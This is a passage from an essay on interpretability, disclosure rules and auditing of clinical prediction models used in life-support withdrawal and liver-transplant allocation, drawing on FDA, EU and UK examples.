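Short models also make mistakes in the data easier to catch. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each input wrongly 1% of the time, the share of forms with at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With five inputs it would be 5%. Data errors matter in medicine too, as the misclassified reports in the cardiac arrest data showed.

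### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data, where each variable has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. On data from a Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS.

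The medical models that Caruana and colleagues compared also support her. The figures are AUCs:

| Model | Interpretable? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

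The neural networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so the additive model with pairwise terms roughly matched them.

Newer and broader comparisons mostly agree. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found neither type of model consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more variables, although their advantage has narrowed over time. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many variables acting together. It also notes that boosted trees, which are hard to interpret, usually outperform neural networks on tabular data, so an additive model that matches a neural network may still be less accurate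 than boosted trees.

The choice of interpretable model makes a large difference to performance. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven general, non-medical datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. On one dataset, the best black box scored 0.974, while two interpretable models, a decision tree and logistic regression, scored 0.932 and 0.358. The best interpretable model came within 0.02 of the best black box on six of the seven datasets and trailed by 0.064 on the other. The best interpretable model was usually the paper's own, a neural network redesigned to use features people can understand. A doctor might find it harder to follow than a points score.

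The case for black boxes is stronger for scans and EEG recordings. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition, but thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, doubts that interpretable models will keep up. Their design depends on how well people understand the problem, and Mishra expects that understanding to grow more slowly than data and computing power. Models that predict recovery from coma often use EEGs, so one of the gravest decisions may involve a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

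A model with a clearly higher AUC may still be less safe for the patients it marks as lost. Suppose one model in ten, of either type, has a hidden flaw that causes 20 extra wrong predictions among every 1,000 patients it marks. If inspecting interpretable models reveals half of these flaws, inspection prevents an average of 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 wrong prediction per 1,000. The interpretable model is then safer only if its lower accuracy causes less than one extra wrong prediction per 1,000. A hospital would need thousands of predictions to measure a difference that small, and nobody knows how common hidden flaws are.

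### Reliability without understanding

Some philosophers reject the demand for interpretability because medicine has never met it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. On this view, doctors should judge a model by how well it performs in tests on the task they will use it for, and some patients will die if doctors choose a less accurate model because they understand it.

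Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can both test a model and understand it. Trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative, so it helps to discard implausible models before a trial. They also find the comparison with drugs misleading. A complex prediction model may be more like an X-ray machine, which only trained specialists may operate because someone has to recognise when it is going wrong.

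The comparison with drugs is also weak when the decision is to withdraw treatment. Doctors can trust a drug they don't understand because researchers tested it in randomized trials, but nobody can ethically test a model by randomly stopping life support. Caruana (2017) similarly argues that collecting the right data on asthma in pneumonia patients would have been unethical because it would have meant denying them the care they needed. Validated reliability is the better standard where researchers can measure it, but for withdrawal they usually cannot measure it precisely enough.

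Irreversibility makes this gap worse. If doctors wrongly send patients home because of a model's prediction, some will return to hospital and someone may notice the error. After a mistaken withdrawal of life support, the error may be impossible to find. This is a strong reason to look for errors before deployment by every available method, including inspecting the model and running trials in which the treating doctors do not see its predictions.

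An interpretable model is not necessarily safe enough for irreversible decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative could be too many, and that black boxes are therefore acceptable only when absolutely necessary. Taken literally, a standard that allows no errors would rule out interpretable models too, because they also make mistakes.

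Rudin proposes a more practical rule: nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The evidence supports the first rule for decisions based on tables of clinical data, where a good interpretable model usually exists, but it does not support a complete ban on black boxes. If an EEG model, tested in patients who had all received full treatment, made far fewer falsely pessimistic predictions than any interpretable alternative, refusing to use it would also lead to avoidable deaths.

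Whether a model must be interpretable depends largely on how doctors use it. Blackman, reviewing both sides of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or that doctors and the model reach good decisions together. On both views, a black box that prompts a second examination of a coma patient is easy to defend, but one whose output could tip a decision toward stopping treatment needs much stronger evidence.

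### Explanations added to a black box

Many developers keep the black box and add software that explains its predictions afterwards. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced the output. SHAP estimates how much each variable moved one patient's prediction away from the average. These explanations come from a separate calculation, and Rudin argues that they must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the original model 90% of the time, a doctor cannot tell whether a given patient is among the other 10%.

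An explanation can also be accurate but uninformative. In one of Rudin's examples, a network's saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". The map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not why they led it to classify the image as a dog. Similarly, a map highlighting damage on a brain scan would not show a doctor whether the model had assessed that damage correctly.

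According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues think post-hoc explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for deciding whether to trust a single prediction. Doctors often cannot tell whether the explanation for an individual patient is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. The explanation may then reassure them without giving them any real information. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models. In another study, empty explanations won about as much trust as genuine ones.

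Hatherley and colleagues still defend a limited use of explanations. People's accounts of their own decisions are often inaccurate too, and a simplified explanation of a model can help a doctor predict how it will respond when a patient's data change. Experiments disagree on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions. Cinà and colleagues add that the criticism applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. If software reports that a patient's glucose level drove the prediction, a doctor can at least check whether that makes sense.

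Developers can test an explanation before anyone relies on it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* recommends comparing the highlighted areas with experts' markings and checking that the highlighting stays in the same place when the image changes slightly. An explanation that fails these tests should not be used in patient care, but passing them is not evidence that the prediction is right.

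### A reason that a family can contest

Explaining how a model produced a number is different from justifying a decision. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) criticises work on explainable medical AI for neglecting justification. Suppose an interpretable model gives the woman with the overdose a 97% risk of death. Her doctor can see that the three failed organs account for most of that risk and that the model gives the overdose no weight. If the model were a black box, added software might also identify the failed organs, perhaps correctly. Neither explanation would by itself justify stopping treatment.

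A reason for withdrawing a patient's life support would be that her organs have not improved after five days of full support, that the drugs have left her body, and that she had told her sister she would not want to live on machines. Her family can contest each part, for example by asking for another blood test or disputing what she told her sister. A doctor can give reasons like these without any model. An interpretable model helps because the family or another doctor can find out what it left out, but publishing a model does not guarantee a reason. The liver-transplant score used for Sarah Meredith was published, and she still could not get an explanation she could challenge.

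A system from Amsterdam for decisions about life support uses visible weights. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) gave 25 invented cases to 36 intensive-care doctors at two hospitals. For each case, they chose whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it. The researchers then calculated how strongly each of 12 criteria had influenced the doctors' choices.

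For each option, the model multiplies the level of every criterion by a weight and adds the results and a constant to get a total, U. Withdrawal always has a total of 0. The predicted share of doctors who would choose an option is

e^U / (sum of e^U for all three options)

The published weights allow anyone to work through a case. Take a patient of 70 who is suffering severely and has stopped improving. Before admission the patient was moderately frail but expected to live more than five years. The doctors expect mild heart problems, moderate lung problems and some neurological disability, which the patient might accept. The table shows the predicted choices, and what happens when one fact changes:

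| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Aged 85 instead of 70 | 14% | 44% | 43% |
| Would probably not accept the disability | 5% | 26% | 68% |

(Rounding means that not every row adds up to 100%.)

This model is interpretable. Its weights show that age influenced the doctors more than frailty did, which surprised the researchers. They also show that the expected length of stay made no significant difference, although doctors had suggested it would. The researchers gave up some accuracy for simplicity by treating each step in age as equally important, even though further analysis suggested that the steps were not equal.

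But the 18% in the first row predicts the share of colleagues who would withdraw treatment, not the patient's probability of death, and it was calculated without any data on patients' outcomes. If the 36 doctors were all too pessimistic about some group of patients, the model would reproduce their pessimism, and its weights would look reasonable to other doctors who shared it. Several of the inputs, such as the expected disability, are also predictions that a doctor has to supply. If that forecast is wrong, the model will give a misleading answer even though its calculation is transparent.

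Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot show why the criteria matter and that it may reinforce majority opinion. To reduce this risk, it displays the percentage of doctors who would choose each option rather than recommending one. The cases did not specify a disease, and four of the researchers had ties to the company that developed the technology. In similar experiments, members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal, so the majority opinion among doctors may not reflect what patients want.

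The weights do give a family something to question, such as why 15 more years of age should cut the share of doctors who would continue treatment from 35% to 14%. Perhaps older patients recover less often, or perhaps the doctors thought an older person had less to lose. The family might accept the first reason and reject the second, but the same weight fits both, so they would have to ask the doctors which it was.

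## What must be disclosed, and to whom

A family can question the weight a model gives to age only if someone tells them about the model. The regulator who allows it onto the market, the hospital that buys it and the doctor who reads its output also need information about it. They all need this information before a decision to withdraw life support. A court can make a company hand over its records during a lawsuit, as one did in a case against the insurer UnitedHealth, but the patient may have died by then.

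Disclosing six facts would expose most of the errors described so far. The first is the model's intended use, because a score good enough to prompt a conversation may be far too weak to justify stopping treatment. The second is which patients the developers trained and tested it on, since a model that works in Riyadh may fail in Glasgow. The third is how doctors treated those patients, because a death after withdrawal of treatment can look like a correct prediction. The fourth is the error rate at the threshold the hospital uses, rather than an overall figure such as the AUC. The fifth is which groups of patients the model is known to fail for, which matters to anyone in those groups. The sixth is that someone used a model at all.

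### Regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical software only if it counts as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals from the body.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
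3. It gives recommendations to health professionals but does not replace or direct their judgment.
4. It enables them to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads a coma patient's EEG fails the first condition, so it is a device. A black box that works from laboratory results may fail the fourth, which requires that doctors get enough information to check a recommendation. Failing a condition does not keep software off the market, but it does bring it under the FDA's rules for devices.

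One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly describe its purpose and users. It still counts as a device because doctors cannot tell which inputs it uses, whether the developers tested it on separate patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

The agency also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry has no time to review anything and is more likely to accept the output. It has not said when a decision becomes urgent, as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

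How urgent a decision is and whether it can be undone are separate questions. A sepsis alert is a device under FDA guidance, although the only harm from a false alarm may be a wasted visit. Yet the agency does not intend to enforce its device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if the software uses well-understood clinical data and a professional reviews the result. The FDA describes this software as an aid to planning and shared decisions. But a falsely pessimistic estimate could lead a transplant team to refuse someone a lung, and that patient may die without one. Withdrawing life support is also irreversible, but a prediction that doctors discuss for three days beforehand is not obviously urgent.

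The law limits the exemption in two ways that could cover such cases. The exemption does not apply to software that meets the criteria for the FDA's highest risk class. The government can also remove the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after giving notice and inviting comments. To use that power well, regulators need to know what hospitals do with a score, because a company may sell it as a planning aid while its customers use it to refuse treatment.

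Regulators can also keep what they learn to themselves. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on American rules for health software, describes WISeR, a six-state pilot in which companies use AI to help Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies, partly over denials that appeared to be wrong. The agency did not announce this, and the public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. In Texas, the AI had approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%. A patient deciding whether to contest a refusal would want to know how often the first answer had changed.

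### Hospitals

Since January 2025, American hospitals have been able to get many of the six facts through their record systems. Developers of certified record software that includes a predictive tool must make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. The health technology association HIMSS lists some of them in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024): who developed and funded the tool, its intended and unsuitable uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Others cover known risks, validation, performance and plans for monitoring. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels.

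The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. A year earlier, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule removes only 14. But it abolishes the model cards and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

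According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers were the teams who buy software and oversee its safety. This answers the first reason well, because a hospital can use a card to avoid buying a bad model even if no doctor opens it at the bedside.

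The third reason leaves a gap, because many tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review. A mortality score may go unreviewed on the ground that doctors can check its basis, even though ONC no longer requires the vendor to give them the information they would need to do so. Vendors still have some reason to supply it, because under the FDA's fourth condition a score that doctors cannot check counts as a device. But the guidance is not binding, and developers usually judge for themselves whether their software qualifies.

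Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. For decisions about life support, a hospital should also ask for the raw count of false predictions at its own threshold, because a perfect record may rest on very few cases, as it did in the first Riyadh test. A large hospital group can insist on these terms, but a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

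The EU's AI Act places this duty on developers. Medical software that needs approval from an outside body counts as high-risk, so its developer must give hospitals instructions that state its intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the training data and the model's performance for particular groups. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. A hospital that buys a model in December 2026 therefore cannot yet rely on them. However, the EU's older rules on medical devices already require instructions that cover a product's purpose, performance and remaining risks.

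### Doctors

Doctors need less information than the hospital's purchasing team, but it has to concern the patient they are treating. The FDA recommends that software flag missing or unexpected data and show how it applied its logic to that patient. To avoid information overload, the agency advises developers to put the facts most relevant to the decision first, with more detail for those who want it.

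The worry about overload is reasonable. A doctor who has to read 31 attributes for every score will soon read none of them. For the 34-year-old woman who took an overdose, a useful notice could be very short:

- The model gives a 97% risk of death. Of 400 earlier patients with three failed organs, 388 died.
- All 400 received full treatment.
- The model does not take the cause of admission into account. Eight of the 400 had taken an overdose.

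The last line gives the doctor a reason to look up those eight patients, four of whom lived. In a longer document, the same fact might not appear until the third page.

A model can pass the FDA's test without being interpretable. The developer can describe its approach in general terms, such as "statistical modeling" or "AI/ML techniques", as long as doctors can also understand the inputs, the data, the validation results and the reasons for a recommendation. Doctors do not have to be able to follow the calculation itself. These disclosures are enough to reveal that a model ignores overdoses, but they may not reveal an error like the asthma rule, which researchers noticed only because they could read what the model had learned.

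### Patients and families

Patients and families need to know that a model influenced the decision, what it predicted, how often such predictions are wrong and what the model left out. They also need enough time to ask for another opinion. Sarah Meredith learned by accident that a score was being used to rank her for a liver transplant. The American rules on model cards and the FDA guidance would not have helped her, because they cover what developers tell the users of their software. Neither requires a hospital to tell a patient about a model, although state law may.

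Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients, like anyone else, a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", as Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) note in *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*. Where the law permits such decisions, the person affected can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

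In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided what that information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not.

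An explanation of that kind could help a family question a decision, for example by showing how much the patient's age counted, as the Amsterdam model can. But it would not expose a self-fulfilling prediction, because changing one patient's data does not show how doctors treated earlier patients.

The right is also much weaker for decisions about life support than for phone contracts. It applies to automated decisions, and a doctor normally makes the decision about life support. The same court held in 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A hospital that followed a mortality score closely might therefore be covered, but both cases concerned credit. An answer may also come too late, because an organisation has a month to respond to a request under the GDPR, whereas half of the American withdrawals of life support after severe brain injury in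 Kusterbeck's figures happened within about two days. The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, although individual countries can make their own rules.

The AI Act adds a duty to inform people about a high-risk system and a right to an explanation of its role in a decision, but only for listed uses. These include the triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general. A family may therefore be entitled to an explanation of a triage score but not of a model that predicts recovery from coma. The proposed timetable would move the latest starting date for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

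The following table compares the six facts with what these rules require or recommend:

| Fact | FDA guidance on exempt software | US model cards, until 28 December 2026 | EU AI Act, for medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | Intended use | Intended use and unsuitable uses | Intended purpose |
| Training population | Yes, including subgroups and sites | Yes | Where appropriate |
| How doctors treated those patients | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
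| Errors at the threshold in use | Validation results, but no set threshold | Performance, but no set threshold | Accuracy, but no set threshold |
| Known subgroup failures | Groups with untested or variable results | Known risks and limits | Where appropriate |
| That someone used a model | No duty to tell patients | No duty to tell patients | Duty only for listed uses |

The most serious gap in these rules is that none specifically covers how doctors treated the patients in the training data. The ten coma models that Schoeffer and colleagues compared could have had nearly identical model cards, although they differed widely in which patients they gave almost no chance of recovery. Hospitals would learn more from a sentence on how the developers labelled deaths after withdrawal of treatment than from an AUC reported to another decimal place.

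### Trade secrets

Companies object that disclosure gives their work away to competitors. A rival could copy a model's equation and its list of inputs, and companies that cannot protect these may spend less on developing and testing new models. But a rival cannot rebuild a model from its number of false predictions, or from the share of training patients whose treatment doctors withdrew. The FDA recommends that developers explain the basis of their software's recommendations in plain language, even if the software is proprietary. If the contract allows it, a hospital can also test a model on the records of its own past patients without seeing the equation.

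In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. This is a sensible way to handle disputes over credit or over how a transplant service ranks its patients in general, but it is too slow for a family who must decide this week whether to withdraw treatment. If a vendor will not disclose the error rate or how it labelled past deaths, the hospital cannot answer the family's most important questions. That is a good reason not to use the model for this decision.

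### Forecasts that patients may not want

Hearing a prediction of death can hurt a patient. *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* (Petersson, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 doctors, nurses and managers connected to two emergency departments in Sweden. The local health authority had developed a model to predict unexpected death within 30 days of a visit, but none of the 18 had worked with it yet.

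Some of them said such a prediction would be like a death sentence if doctors used it to choose treatment or begin palliative care. They did not want the score in the electronic record, where patients could read it online. They also questioned whether it was right to screen everyone, including people who came in with a minor problem. One worried that patients and relatives would think the hospital only wanted to save money or find organ donors.

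The participant who spoke of a death sentence imagined staff telling a patient "we'll not do anything, we'll not bother". That fear is mainly about staff giving up, which keeping the score out of the record would not prevent. If they did, the patient would still lose the treatment, and neither the family nor the next doctor could find out why. A score that contributes to a decision to limit treatment belongs in the record for the same reason as a scan or a blood test.

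The Swedish staff also saw benefits. They thought a warning might remind them to relieve a patient's pain and ask about the patient's wishes, and that some patients might feel safer with more information. Petersson and colleagues interviewed only staff, so their study is evidence of what professionals expect patients to feel, not of how patients react.

Post and colleagues examined the harm of disclosure with a method from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged an act by weighing the pleasure and pain it causes. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the intensity of the pain of learning that one will soon die at −0.9, rather than −1, partly because some people consider constant pain or loneliness worse than death. They gave the duration of the pain a neutral score of 0. Silence might spare a patient some distress, but it might also leave them bewildered and anxious as they got worse, and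 less able to trust their doctor.

These scores are illustrative, and they assume that death is nearly certain. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% is more likely to live than die, so telling them that they will die would be wrong and cruel. Post and colleagues recommend giving predictions as probabilities and stating how uncertain they are, although they accept that even experts find these ideas difficult. They also cite evidence that people wrongly given a terminal diagnosis can suffer financial and psychological harm, so a falsely pessimistic prediction can harm a patient even if nobody withdraws treatment.

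Whether a doctor should volunteer a prediction depends largely on what it will be used for. An elderly patient who comes in with a sprained wrist and gets a high score may benefit from a conversation about their wishes, but the doctor can begin by asking how much they want to know. Once a prediction becomes a reason to limit treatment, a patient who isn't told about it can't object. Patients can still decline to hear the prediction and choose a relative to hear it instead. If the patient is unconscious, whoever speaks for them needs to know the prediction and its error rate before agreeing to stop treatment.

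## Auditing a model whose errors are rare and final

Nobody can tell a family how often a model is wrong about patients like their relative unless someone has measured it. An audit measures this and checks what happens to patients once staff start using the model. Each of its four stages can find faults that the others miss.

| Stage | What it can find | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on the records of local patients | Poor calibration, a badly chosen threshold, groups for whom the model fails | How the model performs on live data |
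| Silent run, with predictions hidden from staff | Missing or late data, too many alerts, a change in the mix of patients | How staff will respond to the predictions |
| Randomised comparison of care with and without the model | Whether the model changes treatment and outcomes | Very rare harms, and faults that appear later |
| Monitoring in use | Software faults, gradual loss of accuracy, changes in treatment | What would have happened without the model |

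### Testing before anyone sees a prediction

For a local validation, the hospital runs the model on its own past patients and counts the errors at the threshold it plans to use. In Glasgow, such a test was enough to rule out the Riyadh program. The test takes little effort because the outcomes are already known. But old records can contain information that doctors did not have at the time, such as a diagnosis code that a clerk entered after the patient went home. A model that uses this information will perform better in the validation than it does with current patients.

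A silent run removes that advantage. The software makes predictions from live data when a doctor would need them, but nobody treating the patients sees the results. The larger Riyadh test worked this way for 831 patients.

Hiding the predictions from doctors stops the model from bringing about the deaths it predicts, but doctors will still withdraw treatment from some of the same patients for their own reasons. Suppose a model marks 100 patients as lost. Doctors withdraw treatment from 70 of them, and two of the other 30 recover. The error rate is 2% among all 100 patients, but only the 30 who stayed on treatment test the prediction, and among them it is 6.7%. The 70 were probably sicker, so 6.7% may be too high for the whole group, but reporting only the 2% would hide most of the uncertainty.

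A silent run can also harm patients if the model detects something treatable and nobody acts on it. This matters little for a prediction of death, because the patient still receives ordinary care. For an alert about a treatable emergency, the hospital should keep the run short or have someone outside the clinical team watch the results.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, has been both careful and careless in introducing changes. It said it planned to run a new organ-retrieval programme in shadow form throughout 2026, before a possible start in January 2027. In September 2019, however, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change into its liver allocation software. The change affected how many patients appeared on the list of candidates for each liver and stayed in place for eight days.

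### Comparing care with and without the model

Although researchers cannot withdraw life support at random, they can randomise which hospitals or wards see a model's predictions. Whether even this is acceptable depends on what staff may do with the predictions. The trial exposes patients to much less risk if a prediction of death only prompts a second examination than if it can count towards withdrawing treatment.

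Such a trial has to record treatment decisions as well as deaths. In this invented example, wards with and without the predictions each treat 1,000 patients:

| | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 | 210 |
| Withdrawals of treatment | 80 | 120 |

If the model had no effect, a gap in deaths at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance more than half the time, but a gap in withdrawals at least as large as the one observed would occur only about three times in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in deaths from 20% to 21%, the researchers would need about 25,600 patients in each group, and more if they randomised whole wards. They can therefore detect a warning sign in withdrawals long before they could detect one in deaths.

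Auditors can use a rise in withdrawals to identify cases for review, but it doesn't prove harm, because some of those patients may have been spared a longer death. They should also record when each withdrawal took place. If doctors stop treatment two days earlier, the number of withdrawals may stay the same, but anyone who would have woken on the third day dies. Accuracy figures cannot replace this information, since a model's AUC can rise while its use is causing deaths.

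### How the UK liver score ranks patients

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score has had a long and unusually public audit. Since March 2018 it has ranked most adults waiting for a liver from a donor whose brain has died. It measures the benefit of each liver in days of life during the next five years:

score = expected days alive with the transplant − expected days alive without it

A patient expected to live 1,600 days with the liver and 300 without it scores 1,300. The highest possible score is 1,826, the number of days in five years.

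In 2024, researchers modelled the score with data from patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, combined with representative synthetic data. They had complete records for 1,808 patients who were ill enough to join the waiting list. The older and younger groups were equally ill by UKELD, a measure of liver disease based on blood tests:

| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
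|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Older and younger patients differ by only 26 days in predicted survival with a transplant, but by 598 days without one (these are medians, which do not subtract exactly). Nearly all of the older patients' advantage therefore comes from the prediction that they will die sooner without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers wanted it to measure benefit. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer without being ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for the list, while many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach the same score.

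The five-year limit explains much of this. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for three years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live for one year without it and 12 with it. The younger patient would gain 27 years and the older patient 11. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older patient four, so the older patient gets the liver.

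The real differences in survival gain between age groups may be smaller. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who did and did not have a transplant, over a longer period. The gain was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. This method also stops counting at a time limit, so it may still underestimate the gain for the young. But the results suggest that a longer horizon would mainly remove older patients' advantage and would not necessarily put the youngest adults first.

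### What the monitoring found

Before the launch, the designers tested the score on registrations they had not used to build it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe how they simulated who would have received each liver if the service had ranked patients by need, survival after transplant or benefit. They judged benefit the best. In the first two years of use, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and survival after transplant did not get worse.

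The service has published regular reports since then. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, compares patients who joined the list before and after the launch:

| | Before the launch | After the launch, by year |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill for a transplant within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Died or became too ill for a transplant within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

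Survival 90 days and one year after a transplant did not change significantly. Deaths did fall early on, but in at least one later year the one-year figure was slightly above the old level. Covid-19 disrupted part of this period, so the score may not be the cause.

Monitoring helped to correct a serious fault in the UK's liver allocation score. The score used separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, built from different data. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a patient with cancer could have a longer predicted survival without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The transplant service updated the models in October 2022, more than four years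 after the scheme's launch. In May 2023, it also removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer.

The cancer fault shows the risk of relying on inspection. A statistician can read the regression models that make up the score, but each model looked reasonable separately. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the problem appears only when someone runs simulated patients through both models. Auditors could have tested for this simply by entering the same invented patient twice, changing only the cancer diagnosis.

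### Why years of monitoring did not settle the question

The dispute about age was harder to resolve, although nobody had overlooked it. In 2015, a patient group warned the designers that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger people gain. In 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that patients aged 26 to 39 had waited about 40 days longer than those over 60 before the score, and that the gap had since grown to 156 days. (It was the gap that had roughly quadrupled, not the wait.)

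The official reports also contained a sign of the change. The median age of adults joining the waiting list stayed between 54 and 56, but the ages of those who received livers from brain-dead donors differed significantly between periods. The service could not judge from this difference whether the new pattern was a fault, because the scheme had no target for how livers should be shared between age groups. The near absence of transplants for patients with cancer was plainly wrong, but a scheme designed to prevent deaths on the list might be expected to shift transplants towards older patients.

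The choice of outcome also favoured the scheme. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, UK policy is to judge an allocation scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list. This is better than counting only survival after a transplant, which would ignore everyone who died waiting, but it gives no weight to three years of illness that a patient survives. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations' joint response to the official review, describes people who had lost their jobs while they waited, and some who had thought of suicide, none of which counts as a death or a removal from the list.

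Better statistics would have settled only part of the dispute. The score was introduced along with a move from regional to national allocation, so comparing deaths before and after cannot separate the two effects. Evidence on what young patients gain over 20 years would take that long to collect. Even with perfect forecasts, someone would have to choose between goals that would each select a different patient. The British Liver Trust describes these goals as giving livers to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most time from one.

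The scheme's defenders have a good case against going back to the old system. Younger patients waited longer under that system too, and it also used a statistical score. Death rates became more equal across age groups after the new score was introduced. Olive McGowan, the service's chief nurse, told BBC News that the priority had to be preventing deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change to help one group would disadvantage another.

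Menon's point is true of any scheme with too few livers, so it isn't evidence that the present division is right. The equal death rates are better evidence, because they make it unlikely that the score helps older patients while causing many more deaths among the young. However, the surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News that young patients deteriorate during a long wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely. The service would have to follow young patients for many years after surgery to test that.

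### What the review recommended

The official review finished in late 2025. Its draft recommendations, as PSC Support's *NLOS* describes them, would change the scheme considerably:

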